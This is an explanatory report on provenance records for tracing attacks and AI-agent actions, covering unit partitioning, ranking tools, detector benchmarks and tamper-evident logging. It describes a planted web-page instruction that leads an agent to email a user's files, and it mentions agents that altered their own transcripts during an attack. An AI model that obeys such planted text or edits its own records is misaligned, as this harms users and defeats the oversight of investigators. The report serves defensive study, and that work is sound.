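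If the requests are independent, only 1,000 of these dependencies are real, about 0.2 percent. The full set already excludes every dependency that time order can rule out. Without time order, any of the 1,000 outputs could depend on any of the 1,000 inputs, and BackTracker's thresholds remove slightly less than half of those million possible dependencies.

The log of these reads and writes has only 2,000 events. The false dependencies come from paths through the single process, so shrinking the log doesn't necessarily remove any of them. A trace from the last output also continues past the 1,000 input files to the processes that wrote them. If another long-running process wrote even one of those files, the graph may also include that process's earlier inputs.

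### Splitting a process into units of work

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) proposed recording units of work within a process instead of the process as a whole. Most long-running programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request or event per pass. The paper's tool, BEEP, finds this loop by observing training runs, then modifies the program to log the start and end of each pass. An output now depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit, which reduces the 500,500 dependencies to 1,000.

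*TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) lists the clues that identify such a loop: it tends to be at the top level of the program, makes system calls for input or output, and takes up most of the running time. The paper's study of more than 100 open-source applications found that this structure is common.

Some units do depend on each other. In an example from Ma and colleagues, one unit in Firefox puts a download request in a queue, and the next takes it out and downloads the file. BEEP has to log both uses of the queue so that a trace can follow the file back to the request. It learns from its training runs which parts of memory link units, so if no training run included a download, the trace would stop at the second unit and miss a true cause.

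A Purdue University dissertation, *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, reports that BEEP captured the minimal causal graph for every attack it studied. This result doesn't show how often training would miss a link in other programs.

*MPI* avoids training by having developers mark a program's tasks, such as the tabs of a browser, in its source code. Its graphs were cleaner than BEEP's and took less time and space to record. But to annotate the code, someone has to find the variables that identify each task and the channels between tasks. *autoMPI*, by Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, presents an automated version.

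TRACE instead analyses the program without running it to find data structures that several threads share. Early versions logged every read and write of this shared memory, which slowed Firefox by an average of 452 percent on three browser benchmarks and increased the space needed by 3,984 percent. Later versions checked for dependencies inside the program and logged only the confirmed ones, which cut the slowdown to 18 percent and the increase in space to 10 percent.

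Irshad and colleagues also report five exercises over four years in which an independent team attacked machines running TRACE. The records contained enough evidence to detect over 80 percent of the attack stages. That figure measures how much of each attack reached the log, not how many false dependencies the units removed.

### Combining logging with tracking

ProTracer also divides processes into units, but it keeps a running set of sources for each unit and object. If a unit reads files *a* and *b*, its set becomes {*a*, *b*}. If the unit then writes a temporary file, that file gets the same set, and so does a later unit that reads it. ProTracer logs these sets instead of every event that produced them.

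The sets save space, but only the units remove false dependencies. Within a unit, everything read still counts as a possible source of everything written afterwards. When Ma and colleagues compared ProTracer with their own in-kernel recorder, ProTracer kept an otherwise idle processor about 95 percent busy, while their recorder used 4 percent on average.

Tracking individual instructions would be more precise but slower still, and it handles decisions poorly. Suppose a program checks whether a password is correct and then writes "yes" or "no". The password influences the output even though none of it is copied there. Irshad and colleagues cite a finding that if a tracker counts every such decision as an influence, up to 97 percent of the dependencies it reports can be false. The same problem could arise when tracking a language model, because text often influences an action without appearing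 in it.

### Joining application logs to system logs

Many programs already log their requests, and these logs can show where one unit ends and the next begins. OmegaLog analyses a program's compiled code to find where it writes log messages, then merges those messages with the system log. ALchemist converts different logs to a common form and joins them with handwritten rules. Neither requires changes to the program.

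In their survey, Inam and colleagues rate OmegaLog's approach high for accuracy and medium for automation, and ALchemist's medium for both, though these ratings are judgements rather than measured error rates. The approach also fails for programs that log too little, and Irshad and colleagues object that the programmer decides when each message is written. If a server logs the end of request 7 after it has read the file for request 8, the trace could assign that file to request 7. It would then include a false cause of request 7's output and miss the true cause of request 8's.

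### Ranking the possible causes

NoDoze and DEPIMPACT keep every possible dependency in the log and select those that seem most worth investigating. NoDoze scores events by how often similar ones have happened in the organisation, then combines the scores along each path. In a simplified version that multiplies frequencies, a path whose two events have frequencies 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72. A path with frequencies 0.9 and 0.01 would score 0.009, so the investigator would look at it first. DEPIMPACT weights each edge by its timing, the amount of data that moved and how many connections its endpoints have.

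In *MINOS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested NoDoze and DEPIMPACT on 14 attack scenarios. NoDoze returned 72 percent of the attack's edges, but only 14 percent of the edges it returned belonged to the attack. The figures for DEPIMPACT were 66 and 24 percent. Both tools finished within seconds. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the low precision is plausible because a rare event is often just an administrator doing something unusual.

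Ranking events by rarity also works poorly when an attacker uses ordinary system tools, because the attack may contain no rare events. The true cause then gets a low rank, though a patient investigator could still find it in the log.

*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (Saito, 2025) removes frequent activity from the graph, assuming it is harmless. Using patterns learned from about 3 percent of the log, the method shrank the search space by up to 52 percent. It could also remove an attacker's step that looked routine.

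### Discarding events

The safest form of reduction drops an event only when it adds no new dependency. One method, called causality-preserving reduction, checks whether a process has received anything new since it last did the same thing:

| Event | Keep it? |
|---|---|
| Process P reads file X | Yes |
| P writes to file Z | Yes |
| P writes to Z again | No, P has received nothing new |
| P reads file Y | Yes |
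| P writes to Z again | Yes, because Y may have influenced it |

For the server with 1,000 requests, every read and write involves a different file, so this method keeps all 2,000 events and all 500,500 possible dependencies.

Dependency-preserving reduction removes much more. It keeps only enough edges for a trace to reach the same objects as before. An investigator would still find X among the ancestors of Z, but the direct edge between them might be gone. LogGC removes activity that seems to have no later effect, such as the use of temporary files. The Purdue dissertation says this cuts storage by a factor of ten without affecting forensic accuracy. Inam and colleagues are less confident, because the original version of LogGC also dropped records of closed network connections, which could include the one an intruder used to send out stolen data.

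They reimplemented eight reduction methods and tested whether DeepLog, a program that detects unusual sequences in logs, could still find an attack:

| Reduction method | Share of log removed | Attack periods found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27 of 31 |
| LogGC | 9% | 27 of 31 |
| Causality-preserving | 22% | 25 of 31 |
| Dependency-preserving, most aggressive version | 92% | 4 of 28 |

This is one dataset with few attack periods, and DeepLog detects attacks instead of tracing them, so the fall doesn't directly measure how many causes were lost. Still, it suggests that a reduced log may be adequate for one purpose and nearly useless for another. Gzip compression shrank the logs from all four test datasets by 96 percent without losing any data, but the whole file has to be decompressed before anyone can search it, which made backward traces more than 1,000 times slower.

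The remedies therefore carry different risks:

| Remedy | What happens to false dependencies | How a true cause can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Units of work (BEEP, MPI, TRACE) | Removed | The tool misses a link between two units |
| Units with source sets (ProTracer) | Removed between units, kept within them | The same |
| Application logs (OmegaLog, ALchemist) | Removed where the logs mark each request | A message is matched to the wrong event |
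| Ranking (NoDoze, DEPIMPACT) | Hidden | The cause ranks too low, but stays in the log |
| Dropping only repeated events | Kept | It shouldn't be, if the check works correctly |
| Aggressive reduction | Mostly kept | The record is deleted for good |

### Why an agent's turns are not separate requests

An AI agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one after another, and every result stays in its context. Each call could depend on the result of every earlier call, so the number of possible dependencies is:

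0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39 = (40 × 39) / 2 = 780

The harness does its work in a loop, like the programs BEEP was designed for, but the passes aren't independent because the conversation history carries over. If the agent reads a planted instruction on turn 3 and follows it on turn 30, splitting the trace by turn would remove the true cause.

A tool that recognised the conversation history as shared memory would avoid this mistake, but it would also link every turn to all later turns, recreating the 780 dependencies.

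Splitting the trace by agent works better. Suppose agents A, B and C each make 40 calls in process 4100. If the trace doesn't record which agent made each call, there are 120 calls and 7,140 possible dependencies among them. If the harness does record the agent, there are 3 × 780 = 2,340 possible dependencies within agents, plus those that pass through messages, files and the contexts that agents start with. MPI treats browser tabs similarly.

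The result then depends heavily on how much a new agent inherits. The next table divides the same 40 calls between a parent and one subagent, which starts after the parent's twentieth call.

| Who makes the calls | Possible dependencies between calls |
|---|---|
| One agent makes all 40 | 780 |
| The parent makes 20, then a subagent with a fresh brief makes 20 | 190 + 190 = 380, plus any influence through the brief |
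| The parent makes 20, then a context fork makes 20 | 190 + 190 + 400 = 780 |

The last row is 400 because each of the fork's 20 calls could depend on any of the parent's 20 results. Forking therefore removes nothing from this part of the trace.

A fresh brief can still carry some of those 400 influences, but an investigator can read it to judge which ones. If the whole brief is "run the tests in this folder and report failures", most of the parent's 20 results are unlikely to matter.

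### Tracking labels through the context

One way to narrow the 780 possibilities is to attach a label to each piece of text when it arrives and pass the labels on to whatever the agent produces. *Agent libOS* does this in the runtime, outside the model's control. Its labels include the data's sensitivity, trustworthiness and sources. Messages between agents keep their labels, so an agent can't remove one by passing the data through a subagent.

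The runtime can't observe which words in the context affected the model's answer, so a cautious system has to give the answer the labels of everything in the context. If an agent makes 40 calls and reads an untrusted page in the fifth, the remaining 35 all carry the "untrusted" label as long as the page stays in context. Agent-Warden also marks too much, for a similar reason.

Labels are more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them, because a call can carry an "untrusted" label and still have had nothing to do with a planted web page. If the labels are complete and a call has no such label, the investigator can rule out a planted page as the cause.

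*Agent libOS* reports that all 33 of its test tasks passed their safety checks, with no unauthorised effects among 119 relevant cases and no wrongful refusals among another 119. These tests measured control over what agents could do, not how well the labels identify the source of a particular action.

### Replaying a step with less influence from its inputs

A more direct test is to change the context and run the model again. *AttriGuard* (2026) does this as a defence against planted instructions, before each tool call runs:

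1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls.
2. AttriGuard prepares a second version of the context, in which earlier tool results have less power to direct the agent. The agent's own past actions stay exactly as they were.
3. It gives this version to the same model and records which calls the model proposes.
4. If an original call has a close enough match among the new ones, it goes ahead. If not, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

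If the past actions were not fixed, a model that started over might take a different but harmless route, and the comparison would mix the effect of that route with the effect of the tool results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. The agent proposes the email, but when the model runs again with the page's influence weakened, it proposes only a summary. The email has no match in the second run, so AttriGuard blocks it. This comparison is better evidence than a label because it tests whether the page changed the action.

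An investigator could use the same idea after an incident, but it would require many replays. Testing each earlier result separately as a cause of the fortieth call takes 39 replays, and doing this for all forty calls takes 780. A model can also produce different outputs from the same text, so each test needs repeating. Running each test ten times would bring the total to 7,800 replays.

Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If a README file and a web page both contain the same planted instruction, the agent may still follow it when either one is removed. Each removal would seem to make no difference, and the effect would appear only when both are removed.

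The opposite error happens when the agent legitimately needed the removed text. If the user asked it to email the address on a page, deleting the page would stop the email even though nothing on the page had taken control of the agent. AttriGuard weakens the text instead of deleting it, which should help if the weakened version keeps the address.

Operating-system researchers can replay a computation more exactly. Inam and colleagues describe systems that rerun a virtual machine instruction by instruction, so an analyst can decide afterwards how much detail to extract. An investigator usually can't reproduce a hosted model's original computation this way and has to rely on repeated samples.

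### Letting a model prune the trace

Minos, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses language models to investigate operating-system logs. It splits the work of tracing backward among several agents. A planner suggests what the attacker probably did earlier, and another agent turns the suggestion into a database query. The query agent counts the matching events before fetching them, and if there are more than 50, it returns the task to the planner for a narrower search.

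Three more agents then assess each event. One argues that it was malicious, another that it was harmless, and the third decides. A memory agent summarises the confirmed events and maps them to the usual stages of an attack, which helps the planner choose the next search.

| Method | Attack edges found | Relevant share of result | Average edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 72% | 14% | 129 |
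| DEPIMPACT | 66% | 24% | 68 |
| A single model with the same tools | 40% | 15% | 120 |
| Minos | 92% | 64% | 35 |

The true attacks had 24 edges on average, so Minos typically found about 22 of them and added about 13 irrelevant ones. A person can read a graph of that size. Each trace took 1,290 seconds (about 21 minutes) on average, which is slower than the statistical tools but faster than a manual investigation.

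The test was favourable in some respects. Each trace began from an event that Wang and colleagues knew to be malicious, whereas real alerts are often false. Some of the datasets had also been public for years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of the attacks.

Minos can also discard a true cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower search may exclude relevant events, though they consider this unlikely in practice. In one scenario, Minos found only six of the eight true edges because it treated an intermediate step as the start of the attack and stopped early. The full log remains, so someone can repeat the search, but an investigator who reads only the pruned graph won't know what is missing.

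Minos may be less helpful when an agent does damage by accident. Without its record of attack stages, its precision fell from 64 to 28 percent and the average graph grew to 98 edges. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood its brief doesn't follow the stages of an attack, so Minos would lose much of the structure that narrows its searches. AgentSight merges repeated events, which makes a trace easier to read but doesn't establish which event caused the problem.

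### Started by, influenced by and caused by

An investigator can know exactly which agent started another and still not know why the second agent acted as it did. These three statements about agent E need different evidence:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The scheduler **started** E at D's request | Start records and the job's history |
| C's file **could have influenced** E's action | A record that E read the file before acting |
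| C's file **caused** E's action | Evidence that E would have acted differently without it |

Ancestry and influence can each exist without the other. E doesn't descend from C, but C's file could have influenced E. A started B, but a page A read after writing B's brief couldn't have affected B unless A later passed something on.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* makes a similar distinction between using information and depending on it. A log can record that an agent received a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Showing this requires a method such as replaying the run, removing an input or tracking information flow. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model may cite text that it didn't use or leave out text that it did.

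In one useful exception, a harness that is programmed to start an agent whenever a certain event occurs can log that event as the cause of the start. D's job caused E to exist in this sense, but D's brief didn't necessarily cause everything E went on to do.

Suppose E deleted a set of backups. D's brief told it to "free up disk space", and C's file contained the line "old backups are no longer needed". Either could explain the deletion. The investigator restores E's starting context in a sandbox with copies of the files and runs each version 20 times. These results are invented:

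| Brief | C's file | Runs in which E deletes the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 18 of 20 |
| Original | Line about backups removed | 1 of 20 |
| Request for disk space removed | Original | 3 of 20 |
| Request for disk space removed | Line about backups removed | 0 of 20 |

Here both texts were causes, because E seldom deleted the backups unless it had received both. An investigator who stopped at the process tree would have examined only D's role, and one who followed only the file would have blamed C. If the provider has since retired the model that E used, nobody can run this test, and the investigator can say only that both texts could have influenced the deletion.

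## How reliable have lineage records proved against deception?

A trace can follow only the edges that the recorder saved. If an attacker gets a false parent into the log, an investigator can follow the log correctly and still examine the wrong program.

### Two uses of the same record

After an alert, an investigator uses the record to reconstruct what led to it. This works if the recorder captured the relevant events accurately. One false link need not ruin the reconstruction, because the investigator can compare it with other evidence. If the log lists a backup service as a shell's parent, but the shell runs a command that agent C's model had requested a moment earlier, the investigator has good reason to doubt the log.

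A detector starts without an alert and has to pick the attack out of everything else on the machine. It needs a truthful record too. Rule-based detectors, which include most commercial EDR tools, also need the attack to match a pattern somebody has written down. Anomaly-based detectors learn what is normal from past logs and raise an alert when something differs, so they also need attacks to look unusual and the past logs to be free of attacks.

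*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the anomaly-based detector ProvFusion, explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the recorder or the operating system, that training takes place in a trusted environment, and that any change to a stored log is detectable. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they exclude most of the ways an attacker could deceive one.

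### Four ways the record can fail

| What happens | Assumption that fails | Defensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains a false parent | The declared parent started the process | Log the actual caller beside the declared parent |
| An attacker passes work through a legitimate program | A trusted program does only trusted work | Trace who asked the program to act and what it did next |
| An attacker makes malicious activity resemble normal activity | Attacks look unusual | Use evidence that doesn't depend on rarity, such as how the activity began |
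| An attacker overwhelms or disables the recorder | The recorder keeps working | Protect the recorder, and raise an alert when records stop or go missing |

MITRE warns that attackers can falsify a parent's PID, which makes later analysis of the process tree ineffective. This is true when the parent field is the only evidence, but on Windows a tool can also log the creating thread and check whether it belongs to the declared parent. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because administrator prompts also produce one. The tool needs a list of such exceptions, or its users will soon learn to ignore the alert.

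A program can also misreport its own structure. Inam and colleagues describe research in which a compromised program reports false boundaries between units of work. With a tool such as BEEP, a false boundary could link an output to the wrong request.

Attackers often work through ordinary programs already on the machine, which security researchers call "living off the land". Rankings based on rarity, such as NoDoze's, are weak against this tactic. RapSheet, another tool in the survey by Inam and colleagues, instead scores an alert by its causal links to other alerts, so several ordinary-looking steps can stand out together, though at least some of them still have to trigger an alert.

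One way to detect attacks that resemble normal activity is to judge a process partly by what originally led to it. R-CAID, a detector that Xiao and colleagues cite as a defence, includes this root cause in what it learns. This method makes accurate lineage more important, because a false parent could presumably make a malicious process appear to have an innocent root cause.

Investigators can also be vulnerable to deception. Some query tools save time by leaving unpromising paths until last, and Inam and colleagues point out that an intruder could try to stay on those paths. In 2023 they knew of no research on whether this would work.

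**Disabling the recorder.** According to Inam and colleagues, an attacker with administrator privileges can usually control a recorder that works at the system-call boundary, such as Linux audit. Recorders are harder to reach if they run outside the virtual machine or use the kernel's security hooks on a specially hardened system. Recorders also lose events under heavy load in normal use, so an attacker could overload one on purpose. A count of lost records helps here too, because a sudden rise is suspicious even if the missing events can't be recovered.

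### Simple detectors and conspicuous attacks

Papers on provenance-based detectors have often reported near-perfect results, but several groups that re-tested the detectors in 2025 and 2026 found much weaker results. Most of the attacks were not designed to fool these detectors, and both Xiao and colleagues and the benchmark study by Guerra and colleagues left deliberate manipulation out of their tests. The results therefore show how well the detectors work before an attacker adapts to them.

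In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) implemented eight leading detectors in one framework. A simple neural network called Velox matched or beat them on five of seven datasets of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Velox uses the text attached to two connected objects, such as a file path and a command line, to predict which kind of system call connects them, without looking at the wider graph. It treats a poor prediction as a sign of something unusual.

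A companion article by Bilot and Pasquier (2025), *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explains part of the earlier success. Some studies had labelled every object within two steps of an attack as malicious, or every descendant of a compromised object, so a detector could get credit for flagging thousands of harmless objects. When the researchers checked the logs by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious objects in each dataset.

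They had not expected text alone to be so effective, and they question whether the datasets are realistic. They cite *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the ordinary activity in these logs is partly synthetic and the attacks are too conspicuous. Liu and colleagues also say that experimenters usually examine only the attacks, which make up a small percentage of the log.

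### A list of familiar program names

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that learns only a list of the names and paths of the programs it sees during training. It then flags any process whose program isn't on the list.

The evaluation compared this allowlist with four learned detectors on four DARPA datasets from 2018. The test period was kept separate from training, each alert threshold was chosen without test data, and each learned detector was run five times. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of attack processes found with the share of alerts that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

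| Dataset | Allowlist | Best learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist scored best on every dataset, but it was still not a good detector. Judging by its published scores, it found about 60 percent of the attack processes on Theia, and more than 80 percent of its alerts there were false. It would also miss any attack that used only familiar programs.

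Velox's results on Cadets show why detection and reconstruction need separate tests. On average, 88 percent of its alerts were correct, so an analyst could have relied on them to notice an attack. But Velox found only about a third of 1 percent of the attack's processes, and the analyst would have had to trace the rest from the log.

Guerra and colleagues attribute much of this to missing information in the datasets. Only 24 percent of the descriptive fields they examined had a value in Cadets, compared with 87 percent in Theia, and nearly 225,000 processes in Cadets shared just 130 command strings. Theia was also the only dataset on which Theseus, their own more complex model, clearly beat the other learned detectors. Lowering the alert threshold raised its F1 score there to 0.62, well above the allowlist's, but someone deploying Theseus wouldn't have known in advance to choose that threshold.

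In one smaller test, the average F1 score of Theseus rose from 0.25 to 0.38 when process-creation events, which record parentage, were removed from Theia. The scores varied widely between runs, and removing the events also changed which objects the model learned from, so this isn't strong evidence that parentage hurts detection. It does suggest that a record can be essential for reconstructing an attack and still add little to an automatic detector.

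### Attacks on real customers

The industrial study by Xiao and colleagues used logs from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users in total, but each test covered only one or a few selected machines. One attack had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud machines. In the other, an intruder was stealing information before anyone installed a detector.

The researchers measured each detector by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen malicious object above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent.

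| Detector | Mining attack | Information theft |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 42% |
| Flash | 54% | 49% |
| Orthrus | 64% | 54% |
| Kairos | 56% | 48% |
| NodLink | 92% | 94% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute NodLink's success to its use of command text. The mining attack encoded its commands to hide their meaning, but few ordinary processes on the machine used encoded commands, so the encoding stood out.

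Even 94 percent is less useful than it sounds. In one day's log of the information theft, NodLink found 11.4 of the 12 malicious processes on average and raised 1,543 false alerts, so an analyst would have had to check about 136 alerts for each correct one.

The information theft also tested the assumption that training logs are clean. NodLink's training data contained the intruder's activity, but it was rare enough that NodLink still treated it as unusual. When the researchers trained NodLink on clean data from a different machine, its AUC fell from 94 to 55 percent, so in this case training on the right machine mattered more than training on clean logs.

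Other results depended on the machine used for training. For a test attack on Windows, the five detectors' average AUC was 87 percent when they had trained on the same machine, 60 percent after training on another Windows machine and 49 percent after training on Linux. On a Linux attack, however, the average rose from 51 to 64 percent when the detectors had trained on Windows, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the more varied Windows data. This increase doesn't support their conclusion that detectors transfer poorly between platforms.

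On one dataset, Magic's AUC ranged from 53 to 81 percent depending on which details the researchers used to decide whether two records referred to the same object.

On a machine whose activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 percent of harmless objects. Some of this activity was new, and some had appeared only rarely in training. The researchers reduced NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25 to 10 percent by grouping similar processes and dismissing large groups as harmless. This could be risky, because attacks can also create large groups of similar processes. In the mining attack, NodLink flagged more than 27,000 malicious processes that came from only 112 distinct programs or commands.

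### Where the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues report that extra complexity does help. Their system, ProvFusion, combines separate scores for an object's text, its place in the graph and its interactions. On six DARPA datasets, it detected 13 of 14 attacks, while the next best system detected 12. It averaged 6 false positives per dataset, against 137 for the second-best method. The result is strong, but the other researchers question how realistic this kind of data is, and the team used labels it had refined itself.

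NodLink's results conflict even more. It was easily the best detector on the two real attacks, but when Yang and colleagues ran it on one DARPA dataset, it produced over 90,000 false positives. They explain that NodLink reacts to anything unfamiliar, including harmless changes. This could account for both results, since NodLink would detect attacks that use strange commands but also flag ordinary users who do something new.

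The researchers also disagree about what a detector should do. Bilot and Pasquier argue that it should find at least one part of each attack with few false alerts, but needn't find every object involved. Guerra and colleagues accept this standard for raising an alert, but also want to know how much of the attack a detector recovers. They add that AUC can be misleading when attacks are rare. On the Trace dataset, for example, Magic had an AUC of 99.7 percent but found no attack processes at its chosen threshold. The industrial study's AUC figures could mislead in the same way.

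### Declared and observed parents

When a new agent, or the agent that requested it, states which agent is the parent, the record should store that statement as a claim alongside what the launcher observed. Neither entry should overwrite the other.

Suppose agent C starts a new agent, F. C began with a copy of agent A's context, so C's history describes everything A did, and C identifies itself as A in the request to start F.

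| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parent | A | The text of C's request |
| Observed caller | C | The conversation in which the harness received the request |
| Observed process | 4100 | The kernel |

An investigator with only the declared parent would search A's context and miss anything C had read since the copy. C was confused, not lying, and confusion may be a more common cause of false parents among agents than deliberate deception.

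F's own statement would be even weaker, because F's only information about its parent comes from the brief it received, and any mistake there would carry over into F's answer.

The declared value is still worth keeping because it may contain information the launcher couldn't observe. If B had asked C to start F, C might truthfully give B as the requester, while the launcher would observe only C. The observed value has limits too. If the launcher is a separate service and everything in process 4100 shares one credential, the service can observe that the request came from 4100 but must rely on the harness to identify C as the requester.

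### Which findings don't transfer to agents

A human attacker who breaks into a machine often tries to gain administrator privileges and hide. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task usually has only the developer's account and no reason to conceal anything, so it is less likely to disable a kernel recorder. It may still be able to change the harness's files, which belong to the same account. An agent that follows planted instructions falls between these cases, since the attacker can influence its actions without direct access to the machine. Record-keeping should not rely on agents behaving well, because some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face altered parts of their own transcripts.

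The detection rates are an even poorer guide, because none of these studies tested detectors on misdirected AI agents. Unlike intruders, these agents have permission to be on the machine from the start, so there may be no break-in to detect. Coding agents also write new scripts and run unfamiliar commands all day, much like the changeable machine in the industrial study, so a detector that reacts to novelty would probably raise many false alerts. An allowlist, by contrast, could miss harmful actions. If agent E deleted the backups with the same `rm` command it uses to clear temporary files, the allowlist would not flag it.

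## Who can alter a lineage record, and how is alteration detected?

Even if the kernel correctly records that process 4100 started a shell for agent C, someone may delete the entry before an investigator reads it. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, warn that an attacker who has gained administrator rights can typically change or delete log entries. A designer can try to put the log out of the attacker's reach or make it tamper-evident, meaning that changes may still happen but can be detected.

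### What has to be trusted

A log's trusted computing base is every component that must behave correctly for the log to be trusted. Bates and colleagues include the kernel's recording mechanisms, the recorder program that receives the events, and the storage in this base. They exclude applications, even those that contribute records. A log that uses cryptography also depends on its keys and on the program that checks the log.

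| Component | What someone who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Kernel hooks | Leave out or falsify events before a record exists |
| Queue in memory | Remove or change records on their way to the recorder |
| Recorder program | Drop records, edit them or add false ones |
| Signing key | Make false records pass the check |
| Storage | Delete or rewrite old records |
| Checking program | Report an altered log as intact |

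An attacker who controls the storage can mainly tamper with old records, and one who controls the hooks can tamper with new ones. Administrator rights on an ordinary machine are often enough to control both.

### Why kernel capture is only partly out of reach

The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they can't read or write the kernel's memory. To start a program or open a file, C's shell has to make a system call, and the hook runs inside the kernel while the kernel handles that call. The shell can't skip the hook because it doesn't control the kernel's code.

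Code with kernel privileges has no such restriction. Bates and colleagues point out that a Linux kernel module, code that an administrator can add to a running kernel, has unrestricted access to kernel memory. A malicious module could disable the hook or edit the queue. An ordinary user may gain the same access through a flaw in the kernel.

Linux Provenance Modules, the system that Bates and colleagues built, tries to close these routes. A mandatory security policy, which applies even to administrators, stops other programs from interfering with the recorder and its storage. The part of the policy that protects them is only 135 lines long. When the machine starts, each stage of the boot process saves a fingerprint of the next stage in a security chip before running it, so another computer can check which kernel started. This check can't detect changes to a kernel that is already running,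 so the design relies on the security policy to prevent them.

The system has more than 170 recording hooks, each placed directly after one of Linux's security hooks. If it can't record an action, the kernel refuses the action. An attacker who used up the machine's resources to stop the recording would therefore halt the machine.

The smallest slowdown was 2.7 percent, for compiling Linux, while a simulated mail server ran 7.5 percent slower. Protecting records of traffic between machines caused a much larger slowdown. The sending kernel puts a digital signature in every network packet, and the receiving kernel drops any packet whose signature is wrong. This cut network throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second. Using one signature for every ten packets raised it to about 1,600. The 2.7 percent figure is therefore a poor guide for machines that exchange a lot of data and sign every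 packet.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing the text almost certainly changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

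| i | Entry | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts B | H(h(0), entry 1) | `7c1e` |
| 2 | A starts C | H(`7c1e`, entry 2) | `a94b` |
| 3 | C starts shell 620 | H(`a94b`, entry 3) | `03d8` |

If someone changes entry 2 to "B starts C", an auditor who repeats the calculation gets `5f20` instead of `a94b` and knows that something is wrong. If the attacker also replaces the second stored value with `5f20`, the third calculation no longer gives `03d8`. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also cause a mismatch.

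But the attacker can recalculate the third value too. The hash function is public and the calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can produce a new, consistent chain. The chain helps only if the auditor has a copy of `03d8` that the attacker couldn't reach.

### Keys that last for one entry

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the recorder computes from an entry and a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute the right tag for a different entry. If the key never changes, the MAC protects the log only until an attacker becomes administrator and reads the key from memory.

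The remedy is to replace the key after every entry. In a simple version, the recorder and the auditor begin with the same secret key, k(1). For each entry, the recorder does this:

1. It calculates tag(i) = MAC(k(i), entry i).
2. It calculates the next key, k(i+1) = H(k(i)).
3. It overwrites k(i).

If an attacker takes over the machine just after entry 3, the only key in memory is k(4). The attacker can't reverse the hash function to get k(3), and so can't change "C starts shell 620" and give the new text a valid tag. Cryptographers call this forward security. The auditor keeps k(1) on another machine and can calculate every later key from it to check every tag.

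The attacker can forge entry 4 and everything after it, so the method protects the record of how the attacker got in but not of what they did next.

It also fails if an old key survives somewhere. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, explicitly assume that nobody can recover an overwritten value. A virtual-machine snapshot can break this assumption. If a service took one just before entry 2, the snapshot contains k(2), and anyone who obtains it can forge entries 2 and 3. An agent platform that takes snapshots therefore has to guard them as carefully as the keys.

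### Cutting off the end

If each entry has its own tag, an attacker can delete entry 3 along with its tag. Entries 1 and 2 still have valid tags, so the log appears to end at entry 2.

Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues built, makes this harder. It keeps a running tag in memory that covers every entry so far, and replaces the tag each time it adds an entry. After entry 3, the attacker can read the tag for three entries but not the earlier tag for two. If the attacker presents two entries with the tag for three, an auditor who knows the starting secret will calculate a different tag and can detect the truncation without help from a third machine. Nitro also occasionally saves a copy of the running tag to disk, which helps the auditor narrow down where a change occurred. It encrypts each copy with a value that it then discards, so the attacker can't read it.

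Someone outside still has to witness the end of the log to detect deletions hidden by a restart or a restored snapshot. The running tag is kept in memory, so it is lost if the power fails. An attacker could delete the last hundred entries and force a restart, and the auditor couldn't tell the deletion from an ordinary crash. Restoring an old snapshot could be even harder to detect, because it brings back a shorter log with the key and running tag that match it.

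A witness is another machine that regularly receives the number of the latest entry and its tag. If it received number 5,000 and the log now ends at 4,900, a hundred entries are missing. If the witness receives an update every minute, an attacker can hide at most about the last minute of records written before the takeover. The witness doesn't need the entries themselves, so the arrangement uses few resources and is fairly private.

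None of these methods corrects an entry that was false when it was recorded. If C misidentifies itself as A when it starts agent F, and the recorder accepts the claim, the chain will preserve the wrong parent.

### The moments before a record is protected

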